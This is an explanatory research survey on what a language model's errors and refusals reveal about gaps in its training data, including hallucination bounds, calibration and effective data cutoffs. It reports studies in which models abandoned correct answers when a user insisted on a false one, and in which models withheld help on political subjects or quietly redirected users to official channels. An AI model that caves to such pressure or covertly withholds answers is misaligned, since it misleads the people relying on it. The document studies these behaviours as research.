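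Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but did not know directly, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The models' answers also became more consistent, so the gain did not come from more varied guesses. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach a fact it has stored. They consider it less likely that the model infers the answer from related facts, because none of the questions required several steps of reasoning. Either way, an investigator who tests a model with thinking turned off will count as missing many facts that the model could have supplied.

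### Rare facts and reversed questions

An outsider would most suspect obscure facts of being missing. Calderon and colleagues compared obscure facts, from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. So for every obscure fact it had not encoded, there were about six it had encoded but could not directly recall. Thinking raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

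This changes the explanation for many long-tail errors in large models, but not in small ones. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters had a much larger gap in encoding between popular and obscure facts. Page views are also an imperfect measure, because they reflect how many people read a page rather than how often the corpus mentions the fact. Even the least visited pages in the benchmark are Wikipedia articles, so the results leave out much of the long tail.

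A model can also fail because a question reverses the order in which a fact appears in the corpus. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it more exactly as a model's failure to name A when given B and the inverse relation, R⁻¹, after training on text in which A has the relation R to B. Swapping the two names does not always produce a valid test. "A dachshund is a dog" does not imply that a dog is a dachshund, so a model that rejects the second statement is correct.

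In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. Thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and nine did better on them. Calderon and colleagues interpret these results to mean that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one of them.

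Two other experiments suggest that the directions are learned separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse, such as hiding words in a sentence and having the model fill them in. These methods worked only if the model had to predict the name that would later be the answer, and the models appeared to store the two directions as distinct entries. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that they could handle inverse relations, with nearly the same accuracy in both directions when the training text included both orders.

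The multiple-choice results are compatible with separate storage. If "Oasis" is among the options, a model can use the original direction to retrieve where Oasis played their first gig, so it needs no stored link from the club to the band. A wrong answer to a reversed question may mean only that the corpus rarely stated the fact in that order. Also asking the direct question can show whether the model learned the fact at all.

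### Present in the corpus but not learned

Passing an encoding test suggests that a fact was in the corpus, but a model can also fail the test on a fact that was there. Wikipedia was very probably in the corpora of all 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested, yet the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. Unless Google trained the smaller model on a much poorer corpus, most of its failures were due to its small size.

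When a model's training corpus is published, researchers can check whether it contains the facts the model gets wrong. In *MAPLE*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) began with 3,254 facts from a 2022 copy of Wikipedia and kept the 1,303 for which they could find a sentence stating the fact, word for word, in the published corpus of OLMo 2. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 47% of the questions about these facts correctly, and the 32-billion-parameter model answered 63% correctly. They were therefore wrong about 53% and 37% of facts that were certainly in the corpus, compared with the 30% assumed in the invented Bayesian example.

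The larger OLMo 2 model had stored at least some of the facts it got wrong. When Joo and colleagues had it write down relevant information from memory before answering, it correctly answered 27% of the questions it had previously failed, but failed 6% of those it had previously answered correctly. It recovered 11% of the facts it had not produced in any of 20 random attempts at the same question.

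Kandpal and colleagues found that rarity explains some of these failures. In *NanoKnow* (2026), small models were more than twice as accurate on answers found in more than 50 documents of their public corpus as on answers found in one to five. A model can also forget a fact during pretraining. In *LMEnt*, a model with 1 billion parameters kept learning and forgetting facts as training went on.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim et al., 2026) tested names that appear exactly once in OLMo 2's corpus. On questions with four options, the model scored 54% with 7 billion parameters and 68% with 32 billion, compared with 25% for random guessing. Educated guesses probably explain part of that difference, because the models also scored between 33 and 44% on questions about events after OLMo 2's release, even though Ye and colleagues had removed every question that any of the models ever answered correctly without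 options.

Ye and colleagues argue that the models store these rare facts but often can't express them. Their evidence is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, which scored 84% on the rare names. But the probe detects whether the model's answer is correct, and a model's internal state could show that it is guessing without containing the right answer. The difference between 84% and 54% therefore doesn't measure how many facts the model has stored but can't produce.

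Facts from outside Wikipedia are still often absent from a corpus. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, describes a check of the company's own corpus. Yandex retrieved web pages that helped to answer factual benchmark questions, and confirmed that training on these pages improved the scores. Only 35% of the pages were in the final corpus. Yandex had collected another 24% but filtered them out, and it had never collected the remaining 41%. Some of the facts may have been in the corpus anyway, because other pages can state them. But the encoding rates of 95 to 98% for Wikipedia facts probably don't hold for the wider web. A wrong answer is better evidence of absence if only a few specialist pages state the fact.

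The Yandex report also gives examples of facts that were present but poorly learned. In one experiment, training on repeated copies of encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to a benchmark gave a score of 59.5%. Adding rewritten passages and question-answer pairs based on the same pages raised the score by 6.9 points. When Yandex later added factual web pages to a much larger corpus, scores improved less than expected and sometimes fell below those from shorter training runs. Yandex attributes this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the mix, which is consistent with the thresholds Gu and colleagues found.

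### Errors that arise after pretraining

Later training can make a model worse at producing facts it learned from its pretraining corpus. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) fine-tuned a model on a specialist subject, and the model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. Its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. Those benchmarks contain different questions, so they don't prove that the model retained the facts it could no longer produce. But a gap in the pretraining corpus can't explain the fall, because that corpus was the same before and after fine-tuning.

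Some stored answers are very hard to get out of a model. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases where a model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, even though a measurement of its internal state ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. Someone who saw only the outputs would probably have concluded that the model had never learned the fact.

The preceding conversation can also cause a wrong answer. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, then had a simulated user insist on a false answer. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters accepted the false answer in 300 of 313 cases, and Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion did so in 159 of 287. In a follow-up on 46 of these errors, Llama returned to the correct answer 16 times with the whole conversation still in its context and 42 times when a neutral exchange replaced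 that conversation. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant. An investigator looking for gaps should therefore ask each question in a new conversation.

### Subjects that a model withholds

A refusal can come from missing information, later training, or a separate filter that blocks the question or the answer. Political subjects help separate these causes because an investigator can ask about different countries and in different languages.

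*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examines how 14 models, mostly from 2024, described 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages. About 3.3% of the responses were refusals. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Missing text is unlikely to explain this pattern, since a developer would normally collect plenty of text about its own country's politicians.

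The pattern did not hold for every model. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures, though it often left out details that most other models included. With its default safety filters, Google's Gemini most often refused questions about people from the United States and other developed countries.

The form of a refusal hints at its cause. Noels and colleagues distinguish refusals that the model writes itself from error messages and fixed texts that recur across many questions. Error messages and fixed texts suggest a filter outside the model, so they show nothing about its corpus. DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, while GigaChat and YandexGPT often gave fixed texts. Refusals written by the model are more ambiguous. When asked about "Clara Petei", a misspelling of Clara Petacci, a Mistral model replied that it relied only on training data up to 2023. It may not have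 recognised the name. A refusal about a recent event may reflect the end date of the data. A model can also refuse a subject because it was trained to avoid it, even without an outside filter. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that traced censorship in DeepSeek-R1 to the model's weights as well as to the online service.

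*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used more closely matched requests. The researchers asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that a request concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The table shows how often models refused these requests in English.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
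|---|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four developed in the United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same request for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models also refused requests about fictional places much less often than requests about China, even though a corpus can't contain facts about politics in a fictional place. So a lack of information does not explain the difference. But the experiment tests whether models will help with an activity and doesn't show whether they have learned particular facts about Chinese politics.

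The refusals also depended on the kind of activity. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising other people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused requests to organise more often even when the activity supported the government. Liu and colleagues then asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three of the four Chinese models did so without refusing and correctly identified 95% of political criticism that involved no organising. Mistaking such criticism for an attempt to organise people therefore does not explain why they refused it.

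Comparing overall refusal rates between countries gives weaker evidence. The gap between the Chinese and US models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But randomly assigning the models to the two groups would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the difference disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out two of the US models.

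The language of the prompt changed how the Chinese models responded to political requests. They avoided helping without openly refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels, in 2% of answers in English and 23% in Chinese. Counting only explicit refusals would therefore miss many withheld answers, especially in Chinese.

### Testing whether a model represents a withheld subject

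When a model's weights are public, a probe can test whether the model internally distinguishes a subject it refuses to discuss. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on nine open-weight models. In every model, the probes perfectly separated 24 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet, from 24 control questions.

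That result is uninformative, because the same kind of probe also separated questions about food from questions about technology, and could even separate questions whose labels had been randomly shuffled. The probe had thousands of numbers for each of only 48 questions, so some combination of the numbers could fit almost any labelling. Frank therefore trained probes on five of the six sensitive topics and tested them on the sixth. Accuracy was between 94 and 100% in the eight models tested, compared with about 50% when the labels were shuffled. The higher figures are probably somewhat too high, because Frank chose the best layer of each model after seeing the results, and some topics had only two test questions.

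The models therefore seem to represent something the sensitive topics have in common. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%, which suggests that a model can acquire this representation without being trained to censor Chinese politics. But recognising that a question is about a sensitive topic requires much less information than answering it, so a successful probe shows that the corpus covered the topic to some extent, but not that it contained the particular facts.

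Frank found more direct evidence in four of the models. Three turned out to have accurate information about the withheld events, and the fourth gave wrong events instead. Frank attributes the wrong events to how that model combines facts with censorship, but a gap in its corpus could have produced the same result.

Frank also compared answers to sensitive questions with answers to matched questions about Western events, pairing the Tiananmen Square crackdown with the Kent State shootings, for example. In one model family, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while answers moved towards the Chinese government's account. The exact scores for this slant are uncertain, because an AI judge assigned them, and in a related test with finer categories, AI judges agreed with a human only 54 to 57% of the time. Even so, a fall in refusals doesn't show that a model has started to give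 full answers.

The makeup of the training data could still cause both slanted answers and refusals. A model trained mostly on official accounts could repeat them even if its developer never taught it to. Noels and colleagues cite earlier research in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China, but not when prompted in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Western developers have little reason to train models to behave this way, so censored text in the corpus is a plausible explanation.

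Liu and colleagues could not distinguish this explanation from two others: developers may restrict more than the rules require because the rules are unclear, or safety training on harmful subjects may have affected how the models handle political ones. The US models in their experiment also refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. The models' training data could be the reason, but so could caution about requests that might put a user in China at risk.

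## How much does a model invent where its data ran out, and does it know?

Researchers have proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a well-calibrated, freshly pretrained model will invent facts of a given kind at least about as often as its corpus mentioned such facts exactly once. An outsider can therefore use a low rate of invention to set an upper limit on how much the corpus was missing, but only if they know how well calibrated the model is, which outsiders seldom do. Most tested models assign lower probabilities to text about unfamiliar things, but without later training they do not express more doubt about it.

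### Estimating what a sample left out

A corpus contains some evidence about its own gaps. Suppose it consists of 20 sentences, each giving one person's birthday. Einstein's birthday appears six times, Marie Curie's four times, Darwin's three times and Ada Lovelace's twice. Five other birthdays appear once each. These five are monofacts, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, uses them to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next sentence from the same source will contain a fact that is not in the corpus:

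missing mass ≈ monofacts / sentences = 5 / 20 = 0.25

This works because each sentence can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the other 19. Those 19 contain the same birthday for 15 of the sentences, but not for the five monofacts. So 5 of the 20 sentences are new compared with the rest of the sample, and the next sentence should have about a 5 in 20 chance of being new. The divisor is the number of sentences rather than the nine different birthdays, because common facts also take up a large share of future sentences.

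With 20 sentences the estimate is very rough. With a million, an error formula in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) puts it within about 0.006 of the true value at least 95% of the time. This holds only if the sentences are independent draws from one unchanging source, which is not true of real corpora. Developers also remove duplicate pages, which can make a fact that was common on the web look like a monofact.

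The missing mass covers only the source from which the corpus was drawn. Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation* that this theory has no separate notion of truth, so for a corpus sampled from Wikipedia, the facts are whatever Wikipedia states. If a developer removed every page about gambling from a web corpus, the source would in effect be the web without gambling, and the estimate would not count the removed facts as missing. The estimate measures what a sample missed by chance, so an outsider who suspects deliberate filtering needs other evidence.

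Collecting more text reduces the share of one-off items, but slowly. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) calculate the rate for data that follow a power law, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. The probability of drawing an item that a sample of size m contains only once is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). They measured word frequencies and found α was about 1.1 for a collection of stories and 1.5 for solutions to programming problems. At those values, a thousand times as much data would halve the probability for stories and cut it to a tenth for code. Facts may behave differently from words, although Cao and colleagues suggest the ideas in a text have a similarly long tail.

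### The lower bound on invention

Kalai and Vempala connect monofacts to confabulation, the fluent false statements that most papers call hallucinations. Their theory concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their main example is a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. Sums are not arbitrary in this sense, since a model can learn the rules of arithmetic. The simplest version of their result makes these assumptions:

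- The model writes without a prompt.
- Each training document contains at most one fact of the kind in question, and all the facts are true.
- The documents are independent draws from one unchanging source.
- False statements of this kind greatly outnumber true ones.
- The training text gives no clue to which unseen statements are true. All of them are equally likely to be true, and all have the same expected frequency in the source.

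Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

invention rate ≥ M − C − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

The invention rate is the share of the model's output made up of false statements of this kind. M is the monofact rate, which is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, n. C is the calibration error. There are at least e^s false statements for every true one, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails.

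C measures calibration over whole statements, since a model can word the same fact in many ways. The calculation sorts all possible statements into groups to which the model gives similar probabilities, then replaces the true frequency of each statement with the average for its group. C is half the sum of the absolute differences between these averages and the model's probabilities. It is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and can't exceed 1.

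To see why the bound holds, suppose that a quarter of the lunches the source will report next are not in the corpus. A calibrated model must then give about a quarter of its probability to lunches outside the corpus. Nothing in its training distinguishes the real ones from the others, and nearly all of the possible lunches never happened, so almost a quarter of its output will be false.

A model that only repeated its corpus would invent nothing, but it would give no probability to the new lunches, so its calibration error would be at least about 0.25 and the bound would fall to zero. Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much higher in general. They describe a model that outputs random unseen statements a share M of the time and random facts from its corpus the rest of the time. This model is almost perfectly calibrated and invents at a rate no higher than M.

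Researchers can apply the bound separately to different kinds of fact, or to facts in different languages. Perhaps half of all reported lunches appear only once in the corpus, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes. But few references to published articles should be monofacts, because authors, universities and search indexes all list them. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that a model's false references probably have another cause, such as limited capacity. An outsider who notices many false references should not infer that the corpus lacked the real ones.

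### Using the bound in both directions

Suppose the monofact rate is 0.20, the calibration error is 0.03 and the corpus has a million documents. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If there are a million false statements for every true one, the third term is only 0.00006. The last is √(6 × ln(120) / 1,000,000), or about 0.005. So:

invention rate ≥ 0.20 − 0.03 − 0.005 ≈ 0.165

An outsider usually starts from the other end, with an observed rate of invention and no access to the corpus. If a model with the same calibration error invents 10% of the time, then:

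monofact rate ≤ 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.005 ≈ 0.135

The rate of invention sets only an upper limit on the missing mass, so a low rate can rule out a large missing mass, but a high rate can't prove one. Even if the corpus contained no monofacts, the model might have invented facts because it was too small or because the corpus contained errors.

The upper limit also depends heavily on the calibration error. If that error were 0.40, the limit on the monofact rate would rise from 0.135 to about 0.505. Measuring the error requires the true frequencies of statements in the source, which even the developer does not have. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) derives a version of the bound that replaces this term with one calculated from the training sample. A developer can calculate the new term, but someone without access to the sample cannot.

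Even an exact monofact rate would measure how much was missing but not identify what. A missing mass of 0.135 for lunches could be mostly lunches in Lima or mostly lunches in Lisbon. The rate would also understate the coverage gaps, because the Good-Turing estimate counts every fact in the corpus as covered, even those that appeared too rarely for the model to learn.

### Questions and "I don't know"

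The 2024 bound works poorly for birthdays because each right date has only 364 wrong ones. At 95% confidence, the third term is therefore 3/(364 × 0.05), or about 0.165, which would reduce the lower limit on invention to zero in the example above. The bound also assumes that the model writes without a prompt, whereas people normally ask questions and a model can decline to answer them.

Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to both in 2025. They treat the training data as N pairs of a question and a response. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible ones, and the response is either that answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question that the training data answers exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N. With probability at least 99%:

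error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, d, is a weaker measure of calibration. It compares how often the model gives a probability above 1/E to its own responses with how often it does so for training responses.

With a singleton rate of 0.20 and d of 0.03, the lower limit is about 0.16 for a billion training pairs. For a million pairs it is only about 0.05, because the third term rises to almost 0.12. This version handles questions and a small number of wrong answers, but it needs much more data to give a useful guarantee.

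The proof compares answering questions with an easier task, classifying a given answer as valid or invalid. It turns any language model into a classifier that accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. On an even mix of valid answers and random wrong ones, the classifier will make mistakes on questions whose answers were not in the training data. Apart from the small correction terms, the model's error rate when answering is at least twice the classifier's error rate.

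"I don't know" does not count as an error, so a model that always said it would make none. Its d would then equal the share of training pairs that contain an actual answer, and the bound would no longer guarantee any errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem rules out a model that seldom errs while staying calibrated to training text with many singletons.

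### Experiments that set the monofact rate

Miao and Kearns tested the 2024 theory by controlling how often facts were repeated. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 statements about films. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of invention rose from about 0 to about 50%. Calibration error also rose, so invention could increase only half as fast as the monofact rate without violating the bound. The relationship between the two rates varied too much across models and datasets for them to give a general formula.

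They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. In one experiment, they held the monofact rate at about 28% and repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. T5-Small, a model with separate parts for reading and writing text, then invented about 40% less. Its training data contained the same biographies as before, so an outsider who inferred better coverage from the lower rate of invention would have been wrong. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chat models, late repetition increased invention, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%.

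Das and Srivastava suggest measuring something simpler, the innovation rate, which is the share of a model's output that does not appear in its training data. Under the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, with probability at least 1 − δ:

invention rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K / (δU))

Here K is the largest possible number of true statements and U is the number of possible statements that are not in the corpus. If K is a million, U is a billion and δ is 0.05, at least 98% of what the model adds to its corpus is false. This applies whether or not the model is calibrated.

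Their result is much less informative about missing text. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound also requires all unseen statements to have the same expected frequency. Das and Srivastava drop that assumption, but their lower limit on the rate of invention then starts from the missing mass divided by the number of true statements plus one. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 0.2, the guaranteed minimum for a calibrated model is only about two inventions in ten million outputs. They also tested simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the rate of failed outputs. However, the judges decided whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true.

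Scientific facts don't fit the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely. Known compounds make some unseen formulas more plausible than others, so a model can go beyond its training data and be right. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adds a "frontier" of plausible unseen statements to the theory. If each of these has an even chance of being true, a model that draws on them should produce one false statement for every correct new one, or nine if the chance is one in ten.

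Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b and a Gemma 3 model to propose a material's chemical formula from its elements and desired properties. They varied the monofact rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 while keeping the number of training examples the same. A monofact here was a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurred in only one training example. At higher rates, both models more often found the exact formulas of materials added to a public database after the training data was collected. A second task, on changes to DNA sequences, gave the same pattern. When gpt-oss-20b was tested on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, both correct and false formulas increased with the monofact rate.

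Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether training sets with more monofacts led to more correct discoveries only because they contained more sets of elements. They gave every training set 10,000 examples and exactly 5,000 sets of elements, and correct discoveries still rose with the monofact rate. The relationship disappeared when they trained for three or five passes over the second-stage data instead of one. The extra passes did not change any training set's monofact rate, but calibration error was now larger for training sets with higher rates.

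A correct chemical formula from a model is only weak evidence that the corpus contained it, since the model may have inferred it from related compounds.

### Whether confidence falls when the text is sparse

An outsider could find thin areas of a corpus more easily if a model's confidence dropped in them. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*. They assembled a corpus of 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, China's literary language until the early 20th century, and trained a 318-million-parameter model on it from scratch. The model had no alignment training, so any doubt it expressed had to come from the corpus.

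Chen and colleagues wrote 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about fabricated ones and 92 that added a fictional action to a real event. In one of these mixed prompts, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying. The model's average perplexity was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for fabricated ones (2.39 times as high) and 132.8 for mixed ones. None of the complete prompts about real events appeared more than once in the model's corpus, so it was not simply recognising sentences from that corpus.

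The difference between the groups is clear, but it is less useful for judging single events because scores varied widely within each group. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen fabricated event would have a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen real one only about 77% of the time. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves, and a phrase such as "the art of flying" may have a high perplexity partly because of its wording, not only because it is untrue.

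Perplexity also depends strongly on style. A separate set of general Classical Chinese prompts had an average perplexity of 229, far above the average for the fabricated events. Among questions about modern things, "What is the internet?" had a perplexity of about 4,300, while a question about artificial intelligence had one of only 65, probably because it used the traditional form "Someone asked... The answer is". The model answered the first with what reads like a Qing dynasty order about manufacturing and the second with Buddhist ideas about wisdom. An investigator would therefore need to compare prompts with the same form and style, and even then a low perplexity would not show that the corpus covered the subject.

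The model's written answers were not a useful guide to which questions were unfamiliar to it. Chen and colleagues counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" in 30 to 50 answers to each question. These appeared in 8.3% of answers to familiar questions and only 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones. In classical texts, officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness before giving a detailed answer. The model seems to have learned the phrase as part of such exchanges.

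The evidence that doubt was more common on familiar questions is weak. The p-value was 0.023, but it came from seven checkpoints of a single training run. Each checkpoint develops from the one before, so the measurements are not independent, and Chen and colleagues call the result suggestive. Counting set phrases is also a crude way to detect doubt. The experiment better supports a more modest claim, that doubt did not increase on unfamiliar questions.

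Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on older English and Japanese models that also had no alignment training. The table shows five of the eight models. The ratio compares the perplexity of fabricated events with that of real ones.

| Model | Ratio | Doubt on familiar questions | Doubt on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese, 318 million parameters | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small (English), 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
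| GPT-2 XL (English), 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small (Japanese), 110 million | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna 1B (Japanese), 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Six of the eight models, all but the two smallest Japanese ones, had significantly higher perplexity on fabricated events. None of the eight expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions, and the difference for GPT-2 XL could easily have arisen by chance. The tests used only 10 to 30 questions per model, so they could have missed a small effect. All the models were tiny by current standards.

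*TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and found higher perplexity for the names of long-tail entities than for well-known names such as London or Google. An entity counted as long-tail if the database Wikidata recorded few facts about it and only one of the English, Italian and Spanish Wikipedias had a page on it. The higher perplexity may reflect unusual spelling more than missing facts. For example, the name of the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel would probably have high perplexity for a model trained mostly on English, even if its corpus described his career at length.

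Calibration also differs between subjects. Cao and colleagues compared how uncertain models were while writing with how well they predicted human text, since the two should match in a calibrated model. As the models wrote more, they became too uncertain and their text got worse. Larger models had much the same problem as small ones when continuing Wikipedia articles and stories. Their fitted trend implies that a model with ten times as many parameters would have about 11% less calibration error on text and 50% less on code. They expected this difference because ordinary text has a longer tail than code. However, they studied only three datasets, and their measure does not test whether statements are true.

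None of these experiments compares a model's confidence with its accuracy for subjects of different popularity. They suggest that confidence tends to fall when a subject is unfamiliar, but they don't show whether it falls enough to match accuracy. If a model gets 20% of obscure people's birthdays right but gives its answers an average probability of 50%, it is far too confident, even if it is more confident about famous people.

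### How training to decline affects the evidence

Later training can teach a model to express doubt, and developers do this to very different degrees. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures the difference with AA-Omniscience, a set of about 6,000 difficult factual questions launched in November 2025. The test's hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it does not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) put this rate at 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the later GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort.

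Suppose two models with these rates both answered 60% of the questions correctly. The first would answer 36.8% incorrectly and decline 3.2%, while the second would answer 20.4% incorrectly and decline 19.6%. Someone who measured gaps by counting false statements would find 1.8 times as many gaps in the first model, although both models failed to supply the correct answer to 40% of the questions.

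When a model declines to answer, it can expose a gap that a guess would hide. An outsider can see that a model has declined without knowing the correct answer, but needs that answer to recognise a wrong guess. If a model declines only when it lacks a fact, its refusals form a list of possible gaps, including facts the outsider couldn't have checked. Lucky guesses, by contrast, look like facts the model has learned. But if a model declines too readily, the list will include facts it could have supplied. The list also can't separate facts that were absent from the corpus from those the model encoded but failed to recall.

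A model with many gaps can still have a low hallucination rate, because even one that had learned very little could avoid false statements by declining to answer nearly every question. The test's main score, the AA-Omniscience Index, rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but does not penalise declining. When the test launched, Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first because of its low hallucination rate, while GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 ranked next mainly because of their higher accuracy.

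A developer can also change the rate a great deal between versions. It fell by almost half between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis found no loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra probably declined more of the questions it could not answer. A reduction in gaps alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the rate leaves out the questions a model gets right.

Training a model to decline also makes the bound on invention less useful. It can lower the rate of invention while raising calibration error, which is consistent with the bound. If a chat model invented nothing but had a calibration error of 0.5, its corpus could still have had a monofact rate of about 0.5.

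Outsiders can try to separate ignorance from caution by changing the instructions. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, t. They would also tell it that a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is nine points at a threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, so the model should always guess. An investigator could ask the same questions at both thresholds. If the model declined a question at 0.9 but repeatedly answered it correctly at zero, the refusal was not a sign that the corpus lacked the fact. This works only if the model follows the instruction, and a model trained heavily to decline may keep declining when told to guess.

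## How is the end date of a model's training data found?

An outsider can often date the end of a model's training data to within a few months by asking about events from successive months and finding where the answers get worse. A gap in time is easier to detect than most other gaps because the model's answers about earlier events provide a comparison. But these tests show where the model's knowledge runs out, which can be well before the date of the last text in the corpus.

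The reported cutoff is the date a developer gives for the end of its data, and the effective cutoff is the date after which the model's tested knowledge drops. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a reported date may cover only pretraining, while later training stages add some newer information. Some developers, including Mistral, give no date for their models. If the weights are public, the release date is a firm upper limit on the cutoff, because the released weights don't change.

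### Dated versions of the same page

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured a model's average perplexity on each month's versions. They took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because a model should be best at predicting the version that appeared most often in its training data.

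For three families of models trained on the Pile, perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy. The newer RedPajama models had their lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, even though their corpus included a copy from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues searched the published corpora and found two causes. First, new web crawls contain many old pages. Other websites copy Wikipedia articles and leave them unchanged, so a crawl from 2023 includes versions dating back to 2016. Second, deduplication software misses near-duplicates, such as two copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The old versions therefore appear many times in a corpus, while the newest usually appears once. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in RedPajama's corpus were versions from before 2023.

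A comparison of two versions of Pythia supports this explanation. The Pile deliberately includes its copy of Wikipedia three times. When Pythia's developers trained it on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. The search also showed that excluding a source does not always create a gap. Falcon's developers removed Wikipedia's own site from their web corpus, but copies of its content on other sites remained.

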